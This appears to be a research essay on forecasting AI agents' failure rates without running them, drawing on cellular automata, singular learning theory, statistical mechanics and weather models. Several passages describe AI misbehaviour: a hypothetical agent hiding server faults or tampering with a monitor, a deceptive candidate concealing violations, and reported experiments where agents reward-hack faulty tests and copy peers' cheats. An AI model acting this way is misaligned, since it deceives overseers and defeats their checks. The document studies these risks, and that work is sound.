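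Nobody has a proof for most of these rules. Rule 30, a class 3 rule, produces a pattern that looks random even when it starts from a single black cell. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered a prize for settling whether the pattern's center column ever starts to repeat. By then, people had run the rule for a billion steps without finding a repeat, but no finite run can show that the column will never repeat. Rule 110 is an exception. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given the right starting row.

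The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea to define weak emergence. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the small-scale facts. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) illustrates this by comparing a pendulum with a pinball machine. A short formula gives the position of an ideal pendulum at any time, but following every bounce seems to be the only way to find the position of the pinball.

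If a candidate agent's failure rate were weakly emergent, a laboratory could learn it only by running or simulating the agent. Some of the server agent's behavior is probably irreducible, since a customer could ask it to compute a million rows of rule 110. But its failure rate need not be irreducible too, because the agent might be equally likely to wipe the customer's records whatever those rows contain.

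### Coarse-graining the 256 rules

Two physicists looked for coarse rules that would predict cellular automata without reproducing all their details. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, a letter from 2004, tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary rules. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
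2. Run the detailed rule for N steps on every possible stretch of three neighboring blocks. This gives a table that shows how each block's later contents depend on its own contents and those of the blocks on either side. So far no information has been lost.
3. Choose a projection P, which replaces each block's contents with a single value and so throws information away.
4. Check whether the projected result depends only on the projected values of the three starting blocks.

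In symbols, the last step requires that

P(F(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = G(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃)) for all blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃

where F is the table from step 2 and G is the new coarse rule. This is the commuting condition again, except that one coarse step now covers N detailed steps. If two sets of blocks look the same after projection but lead to different projected results, no rule G exists for that choice of N and P, and the search has to try another.

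Their clearest success was rule 146, a class 3 rule with complicated, seemingly random behavior. They grouped cells into blocks of three and made each coarse cell black only if all three cells in its block were black. This produced rule 128, under which a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbors are black now.

A short check by hand shows why this works. Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row one step earlier. Those five can come only from seven, and the seven only from nine. A block is therefore all black after three steps only if it and both neighboring blocks were all black at the start, which is rule 128.

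The coarse rule leaves out details that strongly affect the pattern rule 146 produces. Changing a few cells in the starting row can produce differences that spread without limit, but the coarse row is the same as long as the change doesn't create or break up a solid block. Israeli and Goldenfeld call such details relevant, and they call details irrelevant if they have no lasting effect even on the detailed pattern. Dropping relevant details allowed them to replace a complicated rule with a simple one. This is the encouraging case for a laboratory, because an agent's reasoning could go in many different directions without affecting whether it does serious harm.

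The forecast is limited, however. Long black stretches are rare in most starting rows, so rule 128 soon turns the whole coarse row white. This correctly predicts that solid black blocks will disappear under rule 146, but it gives no information about the complicated pattern that remains.

Rule 184 has a coarse description that people might want. The rule is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, where a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. The longer 2006 paper on the project, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, groups the cells in pairs and records only the number of cars in each pair, which is zero, one or two. These three values follow their own exact rule, and they show where the road is empty, where traffic is flowing and where there are jams.

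Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse rules for 240 of the 256 automata, including members of all four classes. Fewer than 240 of them are predictable in a useful way, because some of the coarse rules are nearly as complicated as the originals and others are almost empty.

Rule 110, the universal one, shows both problems. The pattern 01010 can appear in its starting row but never afterwards, because no row produces it. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore assigned 1 to the five-cell block 01010 and 0 to every other five-cell block. Every coarse cell then becomes 0 after one coarse step and stays 0, which is rule 0. The result is correct, and rule 110 is irreducible, so it shows that an irreducible process can have a predictable coarse description, though they add "however trivial". The prediction is a bit like forecasting that an agent will never write a character missing from its vocabulary.

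They also found less drastic ways to coarse-grain rule 110. With blocks of 12 cells, they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible block values. But these projections removed only irrelevant details, so the coarse rule kept all the long-run complexity of the original.

Other universal automata can have more informative coarse rules. In the 2006 paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied a 14-state automaton by Albert and Culik that can imitate every other cellular automaton. Its coarse version has four states and a rule that copies each cell, and correctly tracks three types of lasting structure in the original. But Albert and Culik had left part of the rule table unspecified, and the coarse-graining worked after Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with the copy operation.

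They could not coarse-grain the remaining 16 rules, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right or black and white swapped. Rule 154 is in class 2, so a rule they could not coarse-grain doesn't necessarily behave in a complicated way.

These results show that coarse prediction can be possible even when the detail is irreducible. But in these exact cases, the automaton determines which coarse questions have their own rules, and a forecaster can only choose among those. For example, rule 128 can be used to predict solid black blocks in rule 146, but it doesn't help predict the color of a particular cell after a million steps. A laboratory could likewise find a coarse rule for how long its agent's jobs take but none for how often the agent does serious harm.

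### The cost of finding the coarse rule

Using rule 128 takes little computation, but finding it took a search through many candidates, each of which either worked or failed. With two colors, there are 2^(2^N) − 2 ways to project blocks of N cells, excluding the two that give every block the same value. This makes 65,534 projections for blocks of four cells and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Israeli and Goldenfeld could search all the two-color projections only for blocks of up to four cells.

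*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) extended the search to blocks of seven cells on an ordinary laptop. The program fills in the projection one value at a time and abandons a family of projections as soon as it finds a contradiction. It found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules with blocks of five or six, and no new pairs of rules at seven. It still found no coarse-graining for the same 16 rules. Song and Grochow leave open whether these rules can be coarse-grained at all, because they have no way to prove that every block size fails.

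In their 2006 paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld suggest that the 16 failures may be due only to a lack of computing power. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules had a two-color coarse version. When they tried to project random four-color rules, only about one in 16 million attempts worked. They explain the difference by how much information a rule contains. The table for large blocks is huge, but a short program can generate it from the original eight results, so it has a lot of regularity that a projection can use. In their experiments, the success rate approached 100 percent as rules became simpler to describe relative to the size of their tables.

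They infer that almost all cellular automata have a coarse description at a large enough scale. This gives a laboratory only modest encouragement, partly because some of their evidence concerns nearly empty descriptions, like the one that reduces rule 110 to rule 0. They got a similar result when they repeated one experiment with projections that split the block values evenly between black and white, but they tested randomly generated rules and did not prove the general claim. The argument from short descriptions is also much weaker for a trained network, because it has billions of weights, while an elementary rule has only eight results.

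A 2026 preprint, *From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence*, proves that no algorithm can find the best coarse description in every case, meaning the shortest one for the amount of detail it captures. This holds even for a finite system whose detailed rules are fully known. The proof uses a universal automaton and a coarse-graining that reads one cell at each step. Choosing the right starting row can produce any sequence of 0s and 1s as the coarse history. Most sequences have no description much shorter than themselves, and an algorithm that always found a sequence's shortest description could solve problems that Alan Turing proved no program can solve.

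A laboratory only needs a description that answers its question, which doesn't have to be the shortest possible or cover the entire history. For example, we can predict that about half of a million fair coin flips will be heads, even though we can't compress the full list of results very much. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out forecasting a failure rate, but it does mean that a laboratory can't count on a general procedure to derive the best coarse theory of an agent's behavior from its weights. The preprint concludes that people have to discover useful coarse laws partly through observation.

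Searching for a coarse rule can also involve running the system, which the forecast was supposed to avoid. To find rule 128, Israeli and Goldenfeld had to run rule 146 for three steps on each of the 512 possible stretches of nine cells. Those short runs supported forecasts for rows of any length over any number of steps. If something similar worked for agents, a laboratory could run small fragments of an agent's computation and use them to forecast whole jobs. The fragments might be too short to contain a dangerous plan, but the laboratory would have to check, because it would still be running parts of the agent.

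### What the impossibility results leave open

Wolfram never defined irreducibility precisely. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several possible definitions and argues that each rules out only predictions that must cover every case, extend over unlimited time, or be perfectly precise.

On one reading, a process is irreducible if no other method's computing time grows more slowly. For example, a program that counts bacteria by adding each new one separately needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations, while one that doubles the total each generation needs only n doublings. But two programs with the same rate of growth can still differ in speed by a constant factor, so the faster one can predict the slower one for any finite number of generations. On another reading, irreducible problems are those with no known fast exact method, such as finding the shortest route through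 a long list of towns. Computer scientists often find good approximate answers to such problems quickly.

Real forecasts are never perfectly precise, but people still call the weather predictable to some degree. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that a process can be irreducible and still predictable by any standard that matters in practice. This conclusion is a serious problem for Bedau's account, which relies on irreducibility to show that simulation is the only way to derive an emergent property.

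The argument also relies on the coarse-graining of rule 110 to rule 0 to show that irreducibility disappears at lower resolution, but that example is too trivial to be strong evidence. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a better example, an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110, and the digits independently follow rule 128. The whole automaton is irreducible, but anyone who cares only about the digits can ignore the letters and use a simple rule. An agent would be similar if its reasoning were irreducible but a separate permission check determined whether it could delete anything.

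Even so, showing that irreducibility permits approximate forecasts does not provide one. Forecasting an agent's behavior may also require more precision than it first appears. An estimate of the failure rate that is accurate to within one percentage point cannot distinguish an agent that does serious harm in one job per 100,000 from an agent that does so in one job per 1,000.

A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 seems to present a more general obstacle. It concerns properties of a program's behavior, such as deleting customer records on some input, rather than properties of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

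Suppose a laboratory had a checker that always correctly determined whether an agent would delete a customer's records. For any program Q, the laboratory could build an agent that runs Q and deletes the records only if Q finishes. Checking this agent would then reveal whether Q finishes. But Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a laboratory from proving something about a particular agent, such as one that has no delete command. It also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", like Yudkowsky's nonperson test. Wolfram gives an example of a cellular automaton whose fate becomes clear after 36 steps, although no method could determine the fate of every automaton.

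The theorem also depends on programs that can run forever. If the server agent always stops after 100,000 tokens, a checker could in principle try every possible input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500,000 inputs of that length, which is too many to check in practice.

Probabilistic questions are easier when the agent has a time limit. A laboratory that accepts a small chance of error can estimate a failure rate from a random sample of jobs, however many inputs are possible, but it has to run the agent on them. Rice's theorem doesn't show whether the laboratory could make the estimate without running the agent, because the theorem applies equally to predictors that simulate and those that don't.

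### Forecasts that survive interventions

A coarse rule can be correct for an undisturbed system and fail once someone changes it. In the earlier example, the agent's two plans each lead to a violation with probability 0.02 per step. If the laboratory adds a second monitor that checks the servers directly, the rate for the repair plan might stay at 0.02 while the rate for the hiding plan rises to 0.2, because hiding a fault would then require tampering with the monitor. After that change, the laboratory can no longer ignore which plan the agent is following when it predicts violations.

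Causal abstraction, the framework behind Geiger and colleagues' account of implementation, extends the commuting condition to such cases. An intervention is a change that someone makes to a system from outside, such as setting one of a network's internal values by hand. Each detailed intervention i that the coarse description covers needs a coarse counterpart, written ω(i). The condition then becomes:

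π(φ(i(x))) = ψ(ω(i)(π(x))) for every state x and every covered intervention i

On the left, someone intervenes on the detailed system, runs it and coarse-grains the result. On the right, someone coarse-grains first, makes the corresponding change to the coarse description and runs the coarse rule. If "do nothing" is the only intervention, this reduces to the original condition.

Forecasting a disposition requires the stronger version. To predict what the server agent would do if someone tried to shut it down, a coarse description must treat two inner states as the same only if they lead to the same behavior during a shutdown attempt. Two states might be indistinguishable through a year of ordinary jobs, in which nobody tried to shut the agent down, and still lead to different behavior when someone does.

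## What statistical mechanics offers, and where agents differ

Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that explains how matter behaves in bulk from the motion of its particles. It predicts some coarse properties very accurately while ignoring almost all the detail. Nobody could track the roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules in a liter of air, but an engineer can calculate the air's pressure from its temperature and density.

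### Why nobody has to follow a molecule

Pressure is the force per unit of area that molecules exert as they bounce off the walls. Suppose a molecule of mass m moves back and forth across a box of length ℓ at speed v. Each bounce off a wall changes its momentum by 2mv, and it returns to that wall every 2ℓ/v seconds, so its average force on the wall is mv²/ℓ. Adding up all the molecules, and assuming that they move equally in all three dimensions, gives:

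pressure = 2/3 × total energy of the molecules' motion ÷ volume

The formula needs only the total energy, so it doesn't matter which molecules have most of it.

The force on the wall fluctuates only slightly, because an average of many independent quantities varies much less than any one of them. If each of N quantities typically varies by σ, their average varies by about σ/√N. For the molecules in a liter of air, 1/√N is less than one part in 100 billion. The molecules can depend on each other, as long as the dependence is weak. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell assumed that the velocities of two molecules about to collide are unrelated, which is close to the truth in a thin gas.

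The prediction also stays accurate over time, because collisions pass energy between molecules without changing the total. In a sealed, insulated box, the current energy and volume determine the pressure an hour later, so we can predict it without tracking individual molecules. An agent's weights also stay fixed during a job, but there are billions of them, and nobody has found a few summary quantities that determine the agent's failure rate.

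### Phases of a neural network

Physicists have applied these ideas to neural networks for decades. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes an early result in which a perceptron (a very simple network) suddenly becomes able to learn once it has enough training examples per weight. The most developed version is singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe created and Daniel Murfet and colleagues have applied to modern networks. A model is "singular" when many different settings of its weights produce the same outputs.

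The theory describes an idealized learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, rather than choosing one. It starts with the probabilities before training, called the prior, and multiplies each setting's probability by e^(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L is the setting's loss, or its average error per example. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, which is a distribution over weights, not over explicit theories about what the agent wants.

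A phase is a region of weight space in which networks behave similarly. For the server laboratory, one phase might contain the networks that try to keep the servers healthy, and another the networks that try to keep the dashboard green. The posterior probability of a phase is proportional to e^(−F), where F is its free energy. With enough examples,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is now the lowest loss in the phase, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of complexity.

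λ measures how precisely a phase's weights must be set to keep the loss near the phase's minimum. A higher λ requires more precision. When the tolerance for excess loss is small, halving it divides the volume of settings within that tolerance by about 2^λ, which is about a thousand if λ is 10 and a billion if λ is 30. With n examples, the posterior concentrates on settings whose excess loss is at most roughly 1/n, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this volume gives the λ log n term in the formula.

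The phase with the lowest free energy dominates. A phase whose free energy is 10 lower than another's is about 22,000 times as probable. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes this as a coarse-graining of weight space, in which the contributions of the other phases are exponentially small.

Suppose the dashboard was wrong in a few of the server agent's training jobs. The proxy goal of keeping the dashboard green then has a loss of 0.102 and a λ of 10, while the intended goal has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 30.

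| Training examples | F for the proxy | F for the intended goal | Dominant phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,112 | 1,276 | Proxy |
| 110,000 | 11,336 | 11,348 | Proxy |
| 125,000 | 12,867 | 12,852 | Intended goal |
| 1,000,000 | 102,138 | 100,414 | Intended goal |

The two free energies are equal when n/log n = (30 − 10)/(0.102 − 0.100) = 10,000, or at about 117,000 examples. The switch is abrupt. At 110,000 examples the odds are about 190,000 to 1 in favor of the proxy, and at 125,000 they are about 4 million to 1 in favor of the intended goal. The formula omits some smaller terms, including the effect of the prior, but if these added a constant difference of 5 between the phases, the switch would move by only about 2,700 examples.

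If the dashboard had been right in every training job, the two losses would be equal, and more data would not help because the proxy's advantage, 20 log n, would keep growing. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) warn in *You Are What You Eat* that even when the data single out the intended behavior as the best, a finite amount of data can favor a simpler, misaligned alternative.

This comes close to what the laboratory wants, because it would get a goal class from two numbers per phase. However, λ is hard to obtain. Except in very simple models, researchers estimate it by making many small random changes to a trained network's weights and measuring how much the loss rises. They therefore need a trained network from each phase and have to run many slightly altered copies of it. For an agent that learns from whole jobs, measuring the loss requires data from whole jobs, so this method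 still involves running agents.

### What the experiments show

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues tested the formula on a network with 18 weights, small enough for them to calculate λ exactly. The network compresses six numbers into two and reconstructs them. Its weights form polygons, which correspond to its phases. The theory predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples. When they sampled from the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700.

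In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. They trained an agent, a network with 15 convolutional layers, to move a mouse to some cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the run they describe in most detail, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally learned to go directly to the cheese. At each change, its performance improved sharply and its estimated λ rose, as the theory predicts. The middle stage resembles goal misgeneralization, because an agent that heads for the corner does well whenever the cheese is there.

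These predictions were only that simple policies would appear before complex ones, not which policies would appear or when. In every run, the learning coefficient λ drifted down during the last stage although the agent's behavior hardly changed. Two agents with the same behavior can therefore have different values of λ, so a laboratory can't assign one λ to a goal without considering how the network implements it.

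In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) ran the experiment closest to the server laboratory's problem. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to recognize correctly nested brackets. They left out of the training data all wrongly nested sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could get a perfect score by either checking the nesting or counting the brackets. Only the omitted sequences would show which rule it had learned. With the original data, most networks learned to count, but some learned to check nesting.

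Wang and Murfet used 30 existing networks to measure how individual training examples affected the λ of each rule. They then added examples that should make nesting more complex, and all 100 retrained networks learned to count. A different set of examples, which should have made counting more complex, raised average accuracy on the omitted sequences from 0.31 to 0.50. The forecast was right about the direction of this change but not the mechanism, since these examples lowered λ for both rules, most of all for nesting.

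By changing the data for a language model with 3 million weights, they could also speed up or almost entirely prevent the formation of a circuit that continues repeated phrases. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated λ to study compression in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and found that models with a higher estimated λ were harder to compress. This suggests that the estimates measure something real, though nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. It doesn't show that anyone can use λ to forecast a large model's goals.

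### Gradient training is not Bayesian learning

Real training changes one set of weights in small steps, while the idealized learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which training with small steps and small random batches of examples approximates sampling from a version of the posterior. One condition is that the noise in the updates varies slowly as the weights change. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue that training settles into a modified posterior that depends on which regions of weight settings training can reach.

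A forecast also depends on whether training can reach the phase that the posterior favors. When Chen and colleagues trained their 18-weight network in the ordinary way, they never saw it switch from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though the posterior makes that switch. The two phases may be far apart or have a region of high loss between them. Similarly, very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point, although ice has the lower free energy. The server laboratory could correctly calculate that the intended goal dominates at a million examples and still get an agent that learned the proxy early and kept it.

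*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) identifies a mathematical reason for such differences. The result of training can depend on whether the noise is removed before or after training time goes to infinity. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) adds that there is little reason in advance to expect gradient methods to find the solutions that the posterior favors.

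Some evidence supports the comparison. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report that transformers trained on a regression task first approached a simpler solution that generalized and then moved to a more complex one that memorized the data, much as the posterior does when n grows. The bracket results also support the comparison. But Wang and Murfet still call the link between training and the posterior a hypothesis, and Elliott and colleagues describe it as an open problem. For now, a laboratory could use free energy to decide which goals to worry about, but treating the odds as the chance of getting each goal from a training run would be unwise.

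### Selected agents and rare actions

A physicist can assume that the actual arrangement of molecules is typical, because almost every arrangement with a given energy produces the same pressure. A trained network's weights are atypical, because almost every setting produces nonsense and training searches for one of the rare exceptions. Singular learning theory accounts for this by giving more probability to settings with low loss, but developers also select agents by criteria that the loss doesn't measure.

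Suppose the server laboratory trains 20 candidates and releases the one with the fewest recorded violations. Nineteen occasionally break a rule during testing, and one breaks rules just as often but hides it. The laboratory is certain to release the deceptive candidate, even though it is only 5% of the group. A forecast based on the typical candidate would be wrong about the released agent, even if it described all 20 correctly.

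Averages also become less informative when one event can outweigh all the others. An agent can destroy a company's records with a single action, whereas no molecule can burst a tire by itself. Suppose the server agent's ordinary mistakes cost an average of $1 per job, and one job in a million causes $50 million of damage. The true average cost is $51 per job, but a test of 10,000 jobs has a 99% chance of missing the rare event and giving an estimate of about $1.

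Physicists study systems in which extremes matter more than averages. *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (2026) applies one model of such systems, the random energy model, to learning. In this model, a sum of many random terms is close to its expected value until it crosses a critical point, beyond which its few largest terms make up most of it. A laboratory could model rare harms this way, but it would need to know how likely the most extreme actions are, and those are the hardest to observe.

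Free energy is also insensitive to rare actions, because L is an average. If a harmful action adds 10 to the loss of one job in 10 million, it raises the average loss by one millionth, which adds 1 to nL after a million training examples. A difference of 0.1 in λ would change the free energy more, so the theory could favor a slightly simpler agent that occasionally does something terrible.

### Agents that copy one another

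Failures that share causes don't average out over a large number of agents. Suppose the laboratory runs 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, it should expect 100 failures a day, with a standard deviation of about 10. If failures have a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of agents, the expected number is still 100, but the standard deviation rises to about 315. Most days would have few failures and some would have many hundreds. Adding agents would hardly reduce the variation relative to the expected number.

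Copies of one agent share their weights and often their instructions, so their behavior is likely to be somewhat correlated even if they never communicate. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists shared prompts and common model versions among the reasons failures may cluster. Agents that can read each other's work may also copy each other's violations.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by writing code the instructions prohibited. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

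In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among agents that could read their teammates' earlier submissions, 4% cheated when all of those submissions were honest, and 94% cheated when they included a cheat that the system had marked as accepted. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

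Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the code of six neighbors. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Without warnings from honest agents, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds.

At these rates, a forecast based on isolated agents is very misleading. If each agent in a team of 16 independently had a 7% chance of cheating, the average team would have about one cheater, and about 69% of teams would have at least one. If the system accepted the first cheat, most of the other agents might copy it. The group's behavior would depend mainly on whether a first cheat occurred and how the system responded.

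The effect also varied greatly between models and tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the 256-agent networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Evidence from real deployments is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behavior that seemed to spread through a swarm of agents over a message board, but notes that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem in the team experiments by controlling what each agent saw.

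### Contagion has coarse models too

Strong influence between parts does not make a system unpredictable. The atoms in a magnet influence each other strongly, and physicists can predict when most of them will line up. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that groups of language-model agents follow the same equation as a simple magnet. They repeatedly told one agent in a group which of two opinions each of the others held, and asked it to choose. The probability that the agent chose the first opinion was close to:

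P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the group's current opinion, which runs from −1 (everyone holds the second opinion) to 1 (everyone holds the first). β measures how strongly the agents follow the majority, and h measures their own bias. The function tanh is S-shaped, so an agent's choice can change quickly once a majority forms.

The equation fitted almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. If β is high enough and h is small enough, a group can get stuck on an opinion that its members would not otherwise favor. When the researchers started groups in such states, the equation correctly predicted which pairs of opinions would keep them stuck. It also predicted tipping points. In one case, adding 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 changed the group's view, and the change lasted after those agents left.

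This forecast needs two numbers and no simulation of the agents' reasoning. But a coarse description was unusually likely to work in this experiment because the agents were identical, had no memory of earlier rounds and could see everyone's opinion. A team of server agents with different tasks, memories and permissions would be much less symmetric.

Larger groups can be easier to forecast than smaller ones, as in a gas. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had pairs of agents try to choose the same word from two options. Above a certain group size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. The threshold was as low as two agents for some combinations of model and words, and about 10,000 for others. The winning word was sometimes the one individual agents had initially disfavored, so the result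 could be predicted from the rules of interaction but not from the agents' separate preferences.

Flint and colleagues studied groups this large by measuring a model's choice probabilities for every possible state of an agent's short memory, then using them to simulate the population. They ran the model only in small fragments, much as Israeli and Goldenfeld used short runs to find their coarse rules. This approach would be impossible for a server agent that remembers 100,000 tokens, unless the laboratory first found a much coarser description of its memory.

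We can't tell in advance which model of contagion to use. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found that agents became sharply more likely to adopt a claim once enough peers endorsed it, and that claims spread further when an agent's neighbors were also neighbors of each other. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) found no such threshold for alarm spreading through a simulated crowd. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached slightly more agents when the links were random, although the experiment had little power to detect a difference.

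Even with the right model, a small error in its inputs can change the forecast completely. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, the average number of others that each case infects. Suppose each cheating server agent has six neighbors and converts each with probability 0.15. The reproduction number is then 0.9, and an outbreak will usually die out. If the probability is 0.2, the number is 1.2, and cheating may spread through much of the network. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats the reproduction number as something to estimate for each deployment. A laboratory could estimate it by watching a few candidates interact, which is much safer than releasing thousands of them but still involves running the agent. To avoid running the agent, it would have to use an estimate from earlier models, which could be far wrong, as the difference between gpt-5.6-luna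 and Claude Opus 5.5 shows.

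## What weather forecasting offers, and where agents differ

Nobody can measure every gust and cloud, and small errors in a weather forecast can grow until they ruin it. Forecasters cope by running many simulations at once, replacing small-scale detail with formulas, and predicting only the statistics of the weather for dates too far ahead to forecast in detail. Since 2025 the main weather services have also used neural networks trained on past weather, and researchers' tests of these networks show when a learned predictor can be trusted.

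### Unpredictable days, predictable averages

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a model of heated air with only three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x is the speed at which the air turns over, and y and z describe how its temperature varies. The model has no randomness, but two runs that start almost identically soon differ completely, because a small difference between them doubles about every 0.8 units of model time. A starting error of one millionth grows as large as the variables after about 18 units. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely delays this by fewer than 8 units.

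Over a long run, however, z averages about 23.5 from almost any starting point. The runs all keep returning to the same region and divide their time among its parts in the same proportions, so the starting point affects the order of events but not how often each kind happens.

Some facts about the averages can be derived without a simulation. Since z stays within limits, its rate of change must average zero in the long run, and the third equation then makes the average of xy exactly 8/3 times the average of z. But there is no known formula for the average of z itself, and people found the value of 23.5 by running the model.

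Some systems have long-run averages that depend on how they start. For example, the averages for the server agent that keeps its initial plan depend on whether that plan was to repair faults or to hide them. A laboratory can therefore ignore an agent's starting state only if the agent doesn't lock itself into one kind of behavior.

The real atmosphere is harder to predict than Lorenz's three equations because it has motion at many scales, from gusts to continent-sized weather systems. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the smallest errors grow fastest in such systems, which sets an upper limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast. Suppose a tenfold improvement in measurement adds four days to a forecast, and each further tenfold improvement adds half as much as the one before. Then no amount of improvement could add more than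 eight days.

### Ensembles, parameterization and climate

An ensemble is a set of simulations that start from slightly different estimates of today's weather. If 15 of 50 runs produce rain in Paris on Friday, the forecaster can report a 30% chance of rain. The physics-based ensemble of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has 30 runs with altered starting conditions and one without, according to *CSU-PCAST* (2025). The ensemble also randomly varies the model's formulas, because those could be wrong too.

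The share of runs in which an event happens may not be the right probability for that event. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with land temperatures in 2022 and found that its runs were too similar to one another. Between 39% and 45% of record-breaking temperatures were higher than in any of the runs, depending on how far ahead the forecast was.

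Parameterization deals with processes too small for the model to represent. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and stores one temperature and one humidity for each. The cells in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble are 9 km wide, and many clouds are much narrower than that, so the model uses a formula to estimate their effect from the cell's averages. One simple formula for the share of a cell that clouds cover is

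cloud cover = 1 − √((1 − h)/(1 − h₀))

where h is the cell's relative humidity and h₀ is the humidity at which clouds first appear. If h₀ is 0.6 and h is 0.8, clouds cover about 29% of the cell. Two cells with the same humidity can have quite different clouds, so this coarse description does not meet the commuting condition exactly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call such formulas the leading source of structural uncertainty in physics-based models.

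A predictor could treat the server agent in the same way. It might replace the agent's reasoning as it reads a log file with a formula for the chance that it notices a fault, then simulate what the agent does next. This would reduce computation, but if the formula covers only the log reading, the agent's planning still happens inside the predictor.

Ensembles and parameterization still simulate the system, though coarsely. An ensemble also multiplies the number of simulations, and 50 full runs of a candidate agent would instantiate it 50 times.

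Climate scientists can predict how many days in Paris will be hotter than 35 °C in an average summer in the 2050s, though nobody can forecast which days those will be. A few climate statistics can be calculated without simulating weather. For example, Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square meter, and in the long run it must radiate the same amount back to space. An ideal radiator does this at about −18 °C, so that is Earth's effective temperature as seen from space. The surface is about 33 °C warmer because of the greenhouse effect. Predicting hot days in one city takes far more detail, so climate scientists usually simulate decades of weather day by day, count the hot days and ignore the dates. A laboratory that simulated 300,000 jobs and reported only the failure rate would be using the same method.

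### Learned weather models

A learned weather model replaces the physical equations with a neural network N:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

The input x(t) is the state of the whole atmosphere, and the output is its state a short time later. Developers train the network on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. To forecast further ahead, they feed each output back in as the next input. Training takes a lot of computation, but developers do it only once, and each later forecast takes little. This is the idea behind amortized inference.

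The first of these networks learned to minimize the squared error of a single forecast, and the best way to do that is to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to bring no rain or 10 mm, such a network forecasts 5 mm, which will not happen. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models from 11 institutions, describes ten-day AI forecasts as highly accurate but unphysically smooth.

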